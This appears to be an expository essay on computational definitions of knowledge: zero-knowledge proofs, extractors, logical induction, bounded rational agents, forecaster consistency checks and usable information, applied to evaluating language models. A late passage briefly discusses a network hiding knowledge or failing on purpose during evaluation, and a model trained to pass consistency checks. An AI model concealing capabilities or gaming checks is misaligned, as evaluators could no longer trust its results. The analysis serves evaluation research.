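Any finite set of questions has a fast but unsatisfying algorithm, which looks up the answers in a table. Aaronson applies this to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. He assumes that no realistic conversation exceeds 10²⁰ bits. A table could then list every possible conversation so far, with a suitable reply next to each. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program could pass in principle. A sceptic can only claim that passing takes too much time or memory.

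The table is also a problem for behavioural definitions of knowledge, because it gives the same replies as a person who understands the conversation. A definition based only on replies must treat the two alike. Several philosophers have answered that a program small enough to exist could give those replies only by representing concepts and reasoning with them, so its size is evidence of how it produces them. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a small program would be conscious and a table would not. A claim about knowledge can rest on the weaker conclusion that a program much smaller than the table must compute at least some of its answers.

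The waterfall argument, versions of which were given by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, raises the opposite worry, that nearly everything computes. A waterfall has a large number of possible starting states, and the laws of physics carry each one to a different final state. If we label each starting state with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with a good move in that position, then the waterfall plays chess. Other labels would make it factor numbers. Searle concludes that a computation has no meaning except the one an observer gives it.

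Aaronson replies by asking how we would use the waterfall to choose a move. We would need one procedure to turn a chess position into a starting state and another to read a move from the final state. The second procedure can label a final state "knight to f3" only by working out that knight to f3 is a good move in the corresponding position. It would therefore solve the chess problem itself, and we could remove the waterfall without losing anything. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program with access to a waterfall can be replaced by an equally good program that has no waterfall and needs about the same time and memory. He doesn't prove this, but the burden of proof seems to be on anyone who thinks waterfalls help.

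Complexity theorists had a similar difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P. Under the natural definition, a problem is among the hardest if a polynomial-time algorithm with access to its answers can solve every other problem in P. But such an algorithm can solve those problems without the answers, so every problem in P meets the definition. The theorists fixed this by limiting the algorithm to very little memory. Likewise, if we need a translator to find an answer inside a system, we can say the system knows the answer only if the translator is too weak to work it out alone.

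### Learning nothing from a conversation

Cryptographers put limits of this kind into their definitions of knowledge in the 1980s. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) set out to describe how people with limited computing power learn about something already in front of them. They contrasted this with logics in which every participant has unlimited computing power and learns about events they did not witness, such as the result of someone else's coin toss.

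In the cryptographic sense, a message conveys knowledge only if the receiver could not feasibly have computed it. If Alice sends Bob a hundred random bits, she gives him a hundred bits of information but no knowledge, because he could have tossed a coin himself. If she sends him the factors of a 270-digit number that he already has, she gives him knowledge but no information. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the message, because the number determines its factors, but Bob might have needed years to find them.

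*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989, journal version) gives the example of a reporter who wants to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can produce the same conversations at his typewriter, with the same probabilities, he has no reason to call. The paper defines a zero-knowledge proof similarly, as one in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true, but the verifier could have produced the whole conversation alone, given only that the statement is true. The program that produces the imitation conversations is called a simulator. It must run in polynomial time, and no polynomial-time test may be able to tell its conversations from real ones.

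A standard example involves graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by relabelling its points. Aaronson's version has a wizard, Merlin, with unlimited computing power, who wants to convince King Arthur that two graphs *G* and *H* are not isomorphic. With 10,000 points in each graph, Merlin cannot go through every relabelling in front of Arthur. They do this instead:

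1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose *G* or *H*.
2. He relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, *K*, to Merlin.
3. Merlin says whether *K* came from *G* or from *H*.
4. They repeat this as often as Arthur likes, and Arthur is convinced if Merlin is always right.

Suppose *G* is four points in a chain and *H* is one point joined to three others. Merlin checks whether *K* has a point with three lines. If it does, *K* came from *H*; otherwise, it came from *G*. If both graphs were four-point chains, *K* would look the same whichever one Arthur chose, and Merlin could only guess. His chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million.

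Arthur learns nothing else, because Merlin only tells him the result of Arthur's own coin toss. Arthur could simulate the conversation by tossing the coin, relabeling the graph and writing down the answer himself. He cannot use the record to convince anyone else, since he could have made it up. The proof does rest on the physical assumption that Merlin cannot see Arthur's coin. If he could, he would answer correctly even when the graphs were isomorphic.

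Arthur can also cheat, by sending a graph *K* that he found elsewhere without knowing whether it matches *G* or *H*. He would then learn something from Merlin's answer that he might not have been able to compute. To prevent this, the protocol must make Arthur show, before Merlin answers, that he already knows how *K* relates to one of the two graphs, without revealing which one.

This example is specialised, and ordinary programs can usually tell graphs apart quickly. But Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, who devised the graph protocols, also showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. For example, someone can prove that a large number is the product of two primes without revealing them.

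Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) expressed the definition of zero knowledge in the logic of knowledge in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, and Wang (2020) explains their result in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*. The result concerns secrets that a computer can check quickly, such as a factor of a given number. In a zero-knowledge proof, if the verifier knows before the conversation that it will be able to produce such a secret afterwards with probability 30%, it can already produce the secret with a probability of almost 30%. A proof is zero-knowledge if and only if this is true for every secret of this kind and every probability.

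One half of the argument is that if a simulator exists, the verifier can use it to make up a conversation, then apply whatever method it would have applied to the real one. The theorem uses Hintikka's ideal definition of knowledge, but it describes a computational ability, because what the verifier knows is a fact about the output of an algorithm.

*A logic of interactive proofs* (2021) uses a simplified condition, that the verifier cannot compute the prover's secret. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because a verifier who learned half the digits of the secret might still be unable to compute the rest.

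### Getting a secret out of a prover

Proving that you know something requires a different definition. Suppose Alice wants to log in to a server. She has multiplied two primes to get 1591 (in practice, the primes would be much larger) and chosen a secret number, 100. She squares it, divides the result by 1591 and gives the server the remainder, 454. To log in, she proves that she knows a number whose square leaves the remainder 454. Such a number exists, and under an ideal definition everyone knows it, including a thief. The server needs to find out whether the person logging in can produce it.

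*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) defines this kind of knowledge using an extractor, an efficient procedure that obtains the secret by questioning the prover. Unlike the verifier, the extractor can return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question.

Their example is a proof that someone knows how to relabel a graph *G*₁ to get an isomorphic graph *G*₂. The prover relabels *G*₁ at random and sends the result, *H*. The verifier picks *G*₁ or *G*₂ at random, and the prover has to show how to relabel that graph to get *H*. Either answer alone is useless to the verifier, who could have made an *H* from that graph himself. The extractor asks for the relabelling from *G*₁ to *H*, rewinds the prover to just after it sent *H*, and asks for the relabelling from *G*₂ to *H*. Applying the first relabelling and then the reverse of the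 second gives the secret relabelling from *G*₁ to *G*₂.

A prover who doesn't know the secret can still pass half the time by guessing which graph the verifier will pick and making *H* from that one. Bellare and Goldreich call this probability the knowledge error, κ. Their condition is:

- If a prover convinces the verifier with probability *p* greater than κ, the extractor obtains the secret in an average of at most *nᶜ*/(*p* − κ) steps, where *n* is the length of the statement and *c* is a constant.

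For the graph protocol, the knowledge error κ is 1/2. An extractor can recover the secret within 4*nᶜ steps on average from a prover who passes 75% of the time, and within 100*nᶜ from one who passes 51% of the time. Running the protocol twenty times sequentially reduces the error to roughly one in a million.

Earlier definitions required the extractor to work only for provers whose success rate stayed above some fixed power of 1/*n*. Bellare and Goldreich objected that rarer successes can still matter. If Merlin answers Arthur whenever Arthur passes a proof of knowledge, a cheating Arthur who passes once in a thousand attempts still gets an answer on that attempt. Their definition covers him by giving the extractor more time as the success rate falls. This also lets them show that Merlin's answers are safe, because the simulator can extract from Arthur the relation between *K* and one of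 the graphs, then give the answer Merlin would have given.

The time limit in this definition applies to the extractor, not the prover. Each question to the prover counts as one step, however long the prover takes to answer. A machine with unlimited computing power can therefore know facts that nobody else could work out in any reasonable time, provided that an efficient extractor can get them by asking. Bellare and Goldreich "strongly disagree" with some cryptographers who had argued that it makes no sense to talk about such a machine's knowledge.

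### Polynomial time is a loose limit

Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, sums up the cryptographers' view as "A player knows only what he can feasibly compute." He objects that polynomial time is too generous a reading of "feasibly". Suppose a verifier takes *n* steps in 99% of conversations and *n*⁵⁰ steps in the rest. The usual definition of zero knowledge allows a simulator that always takes about *n*⁵⁰ steps. It is odd to say that the verifier learned nothing when, with *n* = 10, it would usually get from the prover in ten steps what it would need 10⁵⁰ steps to produce alone.

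Pass therefore compares the simulator's running time with the time the verifier actually took. If a particular conversation took the verifier *t* steps, the verifier must be able to produce that conversation alone in, say, 2*t* steps. He changes proofs of knowledge in the same way, so a prover who spent *t* steps convincing the verifier must be able to compute the secret in about 2*t* steps. This defines what it means for a particular prover to know something in a particular conversation.

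This definition is useful even for problems solvable in polynomial time, and would remain useful if P = NP. In one of Pass's examples, a researcher has found a correlation in a large public database after *n*⁵ steps of work, and wants to prove that it exists without helping anyone find other correlations. Under the usual definition, her proof could give those away too and still count as revealing nothing, because anyone could have found them in polynomial time. The stricter definition protects them, but it is harder to satisfy. Pass proves that only trivial problems have such proofs if the simulator can only send the verifier messages and read its replies.

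### Trained networks

Bellare and Goldreich describe a prover as a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a probability distribution over the next message, which closely describes a language model. An evaluator who controls the model can also return it to an earlier point in the conversation by giving it the same opening text and a different next question. This is harder with an agent that keeps notes or acts on other computers, because the evaluator also has to reset the notes or those computers.

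If a network reliably passed twenty rounds of the graph protocol, the extractor would obtain the relabelling from it without anyone needing to understand how the network worked. The protocol's design guarantees this. In each round, the network must answer a question that only someone with the secret can reliably answer, and anyone can check the secret once the extractor has it. Evaluators have no such protocol for most of what they ask about, such as whether a network knows that a patient's tumour will respond to a drug. They can try various questions, but no theorem guarantees that one of them will work.

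The lookup-table argument is easier to apply. A network with a trillion parameters can't store the products of all ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. If such a network multiplies a random sample of pairs correctly, it must be computing most of the answers. This inference fails if the test questions and their answers were in the network's training text, much as Merlin's proof fails if he can see the coin.

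Evaluators can adapt the idea of a simulator to test whether a model's reply would help an attacker, by checking whether attackers can produce an equally useful reply without the model. This test covers only the people the evaluator recruited and the time they had, so its evidence is much weaker than a zero-knowledge proof, which covers every verifier that runs in polynomial time. An evaluator studying a single network also has to replace "polynomial time" with a concrete compute budget.

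The cryptographic definitions are least useful when a network might be hiding what it knows. They let us infer that a prover knows something when it succeeds, but not what it knows when it refuses to answer or fails on purpose. Bellare and Goldreich intended this, since they wanted to capture only knowledge a prover demonstrates in the conversation. They therefore objected to earlier definitions that gave the extractor the prover's private inputs and random choices. An evaluator who suspects concealment will instead want to use everything inside the network, for example by training a probe on its internal activity. The waterfall argument then applies to the probe, which must be too weak to work out the answer itself.

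## What should an agent believe about facts it has not had time to work out?

The accounts of knowledge so far separate what an agent can compute within its budget from what it cannot. But an agent can have a reasonable opinion about a fact it has not yet had time to compute. Someone who sees the number 1591 for the first time might think it about 75% likely to be composite, because roughly three in four odd numbers of that size are composite.

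An agent has logical uncertainty about a fact when the fact follows from information it already has but it has not yet worked the fact out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) contrasts this with empirical uncertainty, using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire that runs a program we know. If we are unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, our uncertainty is empirical and only an observation can remove it. We may also have logical uncertainty about the output because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't worked that out, which we can do by thinking.

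### Why probability theory rules it out

Ordinary probability theory forbids giving a probability of 10% to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although this seems sensible with no other information. One of the theory's laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. We must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the opposite claim, so the probability of a 7 must be 0.

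A laptop can compute this digit in under a second, but the same argument applies to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, which nobody knows a feasible way to compute.

Before we drop the law, we have to answer a well-known argument for it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose probabilities break the laws will accept such bets, so a rational person must obey them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that this demands too much, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book just by knowing one logical fact that the other person doesn't. Suppose we offer to buy or sell, at 10 cents each, shares that pay $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit will buy a hundred shares if it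 is a 7, paying $10 and collecting $100. Otherwise he will sell us a hundred and keep our $10. The only safe prices are $0 and $1, and we have to know the digit to choose between them.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another, along with a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. One approach in this tradition is to let people ignore an implication until they have proved it. This permits the 10%, but it also permits 90%, because it doesn't specify what people should believe before they have a proof.

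### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction keeps the bookmaker but limits his computing power. It has four parts:

- **Shares.** Every sentence in a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- **Prices.** A reasoner's beliefs on day *n* are the prices at which it will buy or sell these shares. A price of 75 cents is a belief of 75%.
- **A deductive process.** A slow, reliable source publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, on day *n* the list might contain everything that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove in at most *n* characters.
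- **Traders.** A trader is a program that produces a set of orders each day, which can depend on the prices so far. It must run in time polynomial in *n*, so it can think for longer each day, but not exponentially longer.

To measure a trader's success before anyone knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues use plausible worlds. A plausible world on day *n* assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that fits the theorems published so far, as far as the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not" can show. The trader has a net worth in each of these worlds. The definitions are:

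- A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.
- A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose a market always prices "1591 = 37 × 43" at 50 cents, and the deductive process proves this sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day.

| Day | Shares held | Total spent | Lowest plausible value of the shares | Lowest plausible net worth |
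|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | $10 | +$5 |
| 100 | 100 | $50 | $100 | +$50 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. If the deductive process never settled the sentence, the same purchases would not count as exploitation, because the trader's possible losses would keep growing. After 100 days, it would be up $50 in some plausible worlds and down $50 in others.

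A trader can also profit without learning whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose "the digit is even" costs 20 cents and "the digit is odd" costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and pay $10 whatever the digit is. If the market keeps offering these prices on new digits, a trader can exploit it once the deductive process has published that each digit is either even or odd.

The polynomial-time limit applies to the traders, not to the reasoner who sets the prices. Bellare and Goldreich's definition of knowledge similarly limits the extractor but allows the prover unlimited computing power. Polynomial time isn't essential, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as *n*² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Which beliefs count as reasonable therefore depends explicitly on the traders' budget.

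### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion by giving an algorithm that does. The algorithm has three components.

The first is a market maker that can limit any single trader's profit. It examines the trader's strategy for the day and can always find prices that limit the trader's profit on day *n* to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, so the trader's total profit stays below $1. For example, if a trader buys below 60 cents and sells above it, the market maker sets the price at 60 cents and the trader does nothing. If the trader would buy at every price, the market maker charges $1, and the trader cannot gain.

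Such prices exist only because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader allowed to buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise would trade at every price. If the trader's orders must change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

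The second component is a budgeter, which scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a set amount.

The third is a trading firm, which combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows, and ignores it if it hasn't finished. The *k*th trader joins on day *k*. The firm runs a copy of that trader for each possible loss limit of *b* dollars and multiplies the copy's orders by 2^−(*k*+*b*). With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total. So if any one trader could make unlimited profits from the market, the firm could too.

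The algorithm then runs the market maker against the firm. The market maker keeps the firm's profit below $1, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader in the firm.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors around only two of these: a computer can calculate the prices that represent the inductor's beliefs, and no efficient trader can exploit those prices. Ten of the other properties follow from these two. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed.

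**Coherence in the limit.** The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and earn 20 cents each time. The final prices obey all the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove end up strictly between $0 and $1.

Prices can become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. The deductive process can confirm this for input *n* only by running the program, which may take until long after day *n*. Even so, the day-*n* price of a share in "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*" approaches $1 as *n* grows. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents in profit and repeat. The same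 holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Suppose traders can buy shares in claims that ever more distant digits of π are 7s, and each share pays $1 if its claim is true. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy a share in every claim and earn an average of about 2 cents per share, since about one in ten would pay out. The price therefore approaches 10 cents. The theorem assumes that no efficient method can pick out digits that are more or less likely than average to be 7s. Nobody has proved this about π, so the 10% figure depends on something like a hardness assumption.

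The market's prices are calibrated in a limited sense. If the proportion of true sentences among those in such a sequence priced at about 80 cents settles down, it settles at about 80%. But it may not settle. Suppose the sequence contains one claim about an unpredictable digit, then ten copies of a claim about another, then a hundred copies of a claim about a third, and so on. A price of 50 cents is right for every claim, but the latest batch dominates the record, so the proportion of true claims will usually be far from 50%.

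**Self-trust.** A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. Its price today approaches the price it expects to set later, so it doesn't expect to become more confident on average. Given that its later price for a sentence will be above 95 cents, its price for that sentence today is at least about 95 cents. It can also price self-referential sentences. For a sequence of sentences of the form "my price today is below 80 cents", the price moves so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

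These results support the criterion in roughly the same way that Dutch book arguments support ordinary probability theory, since one simple requirement implies many properties that we wanted separately. But they all describe only what happens eventually.

### The price of generality

The algorithm is far too slow to use because it finds each day's prices by trying one set after another until one works against every trader in the firm. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that no computer can run but that has influenced practical methods.

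There is also no general way to know how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin of error and compute a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether a given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price missed a deadline. Every unprovable sentence would miss one, because its price settles below $1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for theories of arithmetic like these, so no program can compute the deadlines.

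A logical inductor also can't focus on a particular question. A mathematician who cares about one conjecture will study related results and ignore the rest, but the algorithm adds more traders each day whether or not they are relevant to that conjecture. This is a serious omission for a theory of limited reasoning, because much of what a limited reasoner has to do is decide what to think about.

### From beliefs to choices

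Agents also have to act under logical uncertainty. Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and another pays 0.6. According to standard decision theory, we should calculate the digit and take the first option if it is 1. Since we can't calculate it, it is sensible to take the 0.6.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) argues that an agent can't decide how to bet on a conjecture by computing expected payoffs from a logical inductor's prices, because this requires claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The paper's own theory uses only the rewards the agent actually receives. It describes how an agent should learn over a long sequence of decisions, but it doesn't give the odds for a single bet on a conjecture, and the paper argues that no theory could.

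In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. The agent also has a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
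- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, in those tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Neither condition constrains the agent much alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it chooses. To see how the conditions work together, suppose that each round offers a choice between a new distant binary digit of π and a known payment *x*, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly *x*. It always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the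 agent can't predict the digits, they pay 0.5 on average when it tests this hypothesis, which is more than the hypothesis promises. The agent's estimates must therefore also eventually reach at least 0.49, and repeating the argument with 0.499 and so on brings this bound arbitrarily close to 0.5.

The agent's estimate must now be at least the larger of *x* and 0.5. Because the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by nearly always taking the payment when *x* is above 0.5 and the digit when *x* is below 0.5.

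Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 from digits of π loses about 0.4 on average each time it wins with a full bid, and soon lacks the wealth to bid that much. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, so even one that has run out of wealth can eventually bid again.

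In one version, hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) units of money in round *n*. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but all hypotheses together receive only about 24 units in the first million rounds. Overestimating rewards uses up this money, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by less than 0.00003 per round on average over those rounds.

One theorem assumes that in every round the agent can quickly identify an option and quickly compute an amount of reward that the option guarantees. In the long run, the agent's average reward will then be at least the average of the guaranteed amounts. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and estimates its reward at the guaranteed amount. The actual reward never falls below the estimate, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. Therefore, nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could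 have taken a guaranteed payment instead.

The guarantee holds even when the payoffs depend on the agent's own reasoning. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it would choose and would therefore prefer the other one, which is a contradiction. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5.

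The auction takes much less computation than logical induction. An agent that uses it generally can't be as fast as the hypotheses it covers, but it needs only slightly more time. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their approach with bounded optimality, which means running the best program available for a given machine and environment. The best program is hard to find, whereas the auction is a general recipe. However, an agent built with the auction may behave badly for a long time before it learns. Their criterion also doesn't guarantee that an agent's beliefs are coherent, and they leave open whether a modified version could.

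### Can we test one finite system?

In both theories, an agent believes *p* to some degree at a particular time. For a logical inductor, this means that it will buy or sell shares in *p* at a given price on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture these prices in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. What the agent could infer with more work doesn't count toward its beliefs until it affects a price.

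We find out what an agent believes by looking up its prices, which is a behavioural method. The computational limit applies when we judge whether those beliefs are reasonable. Under an ideal standard, a claim about a digit of π must be priced at $0 or $1. Under the resource-bounded standard, a sequence of prices is acceptable if no trader working within the computational limit can make unbounded profit from it.

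No finite test can show whether a system meets this standard. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion rules out only unlimited profits. So a system could give absurd answers to every question in an evaluation without violating the criterion, or give excellent answers and violate it later. Aaronson's definition of knowledge, which applies to infinite families of questions, has the same problem.

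An evaluator can instead choose particular traders, questions and stakes, and measure how much the traders win. If they win a lot, the system's beliefs have a definite flaw, but if they win nothing, other traders might still be able to win.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) runs a test of this kind on language models that predict future events. Most of the uncertainty in the questions is empirical, but the relations between them are logical. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, we know something is wrong before the result is in.

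They use ten checks, listed below with the result for an imaginary forecaster that answers 50% to everything.

| Check | What a consistent forecaster must do | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Give *P* and not-*P* probabilities that add up to 1 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Give two wordings of a question the same probability | Yes |
| Consequence | Make *Q* at least as probable as *P* if *P* implies *Q* | Yes |
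| And | Make "*P* and *Q*" no more probable than either, and at least their sum minus 1 | Yes |
| Or | Make "*P* or *Q*" at least as probable as either, and no more than their sum | Yes |
| And–or | Make *P* plus *Q* equal "*P* and *Q*" plus "*P* or *Q*" | Yes |
| Expected evidence | Make *P* equal the weighted average of its probabilities given *Q* and given not-*Q* | Yes |
| But | Make "*P* or *Q*" equal *P* plus "*Q* but not *P*" | No |
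| Conditional | Make *P* times "*Q* given *P*" equal "*P* and *Q*" | No |
| Double conditional | Do the same for a chain of three events | No |

Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee. They treat the forecasts as prices from an automated market. A trader who moves the probability of an event from *p* to *q* receives ln(*q*/*p*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. If the forecaster gives an event probability *a* and its negation probability *b*, the largest guaranteed profit is:

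- −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

Suppose the forecaster gives 50% for the event and 60% for its negation. The trader moves these to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.7 cents on the first question and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second. The profit is about 1 cent either way. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the guaranteed profit is at least this large. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is nearly 6 cents because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

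They tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that were current in 2024, with and without a chain of thought. The questions came from two forecasting websites and from news articles, and were about events after the models' training data ended. For most forecasters, they ran 500 sets of related questions for each check, asking each question separately. They then compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

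More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including the conditional ones, but other checks gave little information. One reason may be that a model can pass seven of the ten checks without knowing anything about the world, as the imaginary forecaster shows.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by removing the inconsistencies. Their program asks a model several related questions and replaces its answers with the trader's corrected prices, so the 50% above would become 45%. With GPT-4o-mini, the program reduced failures on the negation check from 43% to 9%. But it didn't improve consistency on checks it hadn't used, or make the forecasts more accurate. So the correlation seems to arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and it may disappear if developers train a model to pass the checks.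 An evaluator who uses consistency as evidence of accuracy should keep some checks secret.

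## When does a language model know something it does not say?

A logical inductor lists all its beliefs as prices, but a language model has no such list. To find out what it believes, we can ask it questions or examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a text. The two methods often give different results. A model may give a wrong answer even though its activations distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, and an evaluator then has to decide whether the model knows the answer.

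A model's activations can contain the answer in some form without the model knowing it. Eve's ciphertext contained Alice's message, but Eve couldn't read it. We need a measure of information that accounts for the reader's computational limits.

### Usable information

Shannon's information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power, so it corresponds to an ideal definition of knowledge. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a similar measure for an observer with limited computing power.

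They start with a predictive family *V*, the set of prediction methods the observer may use. Each method takes a clue *X*, or no clue (written ∅), and gives a probability for every possible value of the unknown *Y*. The observer must always be free to ignore the clue. If a method gave the true value a probability of *p*, we charge it −log₂ *p* bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, about 0.15 bits for 90%, and about 3.3 bits for 10%. The definitions are:

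- The conditional *V*-entropy, *H*_V(*Y*|*X*), is the lowest average charge that methods in *V* can achieve, or get arbitrarily close to, with the clue.
- The *V*-entropy, *H*_V(*Y*|∅), is the same without the clue.
- The usable information is the difference, *I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*|∅) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*).

If *V* contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon information.

Suppose an army sends one of two equally likely one-bit messages, 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait". The sender tosses a coin to choose a key of 1 or 0, then transmits 1 if the message and key differ and 0 if they match. An interceptor has both the transmitted bit and the key.

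| Transmitted bit | Key | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (wait) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (wait) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (attack) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (attack) |

The transmitted bit and the key together determine the message, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. Suppose *V* contains only linear methods, which multiply each clue by a fixed weight, add the results and convert the total into a probability. A transmitted 1 means "attack" when the key is 0 and "wait" when the key is 1, so no fixed weight on it helps. The best linear method always assigns each message a probability of 50%. Its average log loss is 1 bit with or without the clues, so the usable information is zero.

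Now suppose a program decrypts the message and replaces the transmitted bit with the result. A linear method can give the new bit all the weight, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the program. In Shannon's theory, no processing of *X* can increase the information it carries about *Y* (the data-processing inequality). Processing can increase usable information, however, because it can perform computations that the methods in *V* cannot.

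Xu and colleagues give a more realistic example with RSA encryption. An encrypted text and its original carry the same Shannon information about the text's topic, but software that classifies ordinary language can learn almost nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the text. Usable information can also depend on the direction of prediction. A polynomial-time observer given two large primes can predict their product perfectly, but the product is little help in predicting the primes if factoring is hard.

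Suppose we draw a question at random from a list in which every question has one right answer. The wording determines the answer, so it carries all the Shannon information about the answer. A language model computes its activations from the wording, so they can't carry more. An untrained network's activations would carry as much of this information as a trained network's, as long as they differed for different questions. Training can make the answer readable from the activations by a simple method, and usable information measures that change.

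When the data have many dimensions, usable information is also easier than Shannon information to estimate from examples. For one linear family, Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error, and this bound halves whenever the number of examples quadruples.

### What a limited observer can learn

To calculate usable information, we have to choose what to predict. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much structure a limited observer can extract from a whole dataset.

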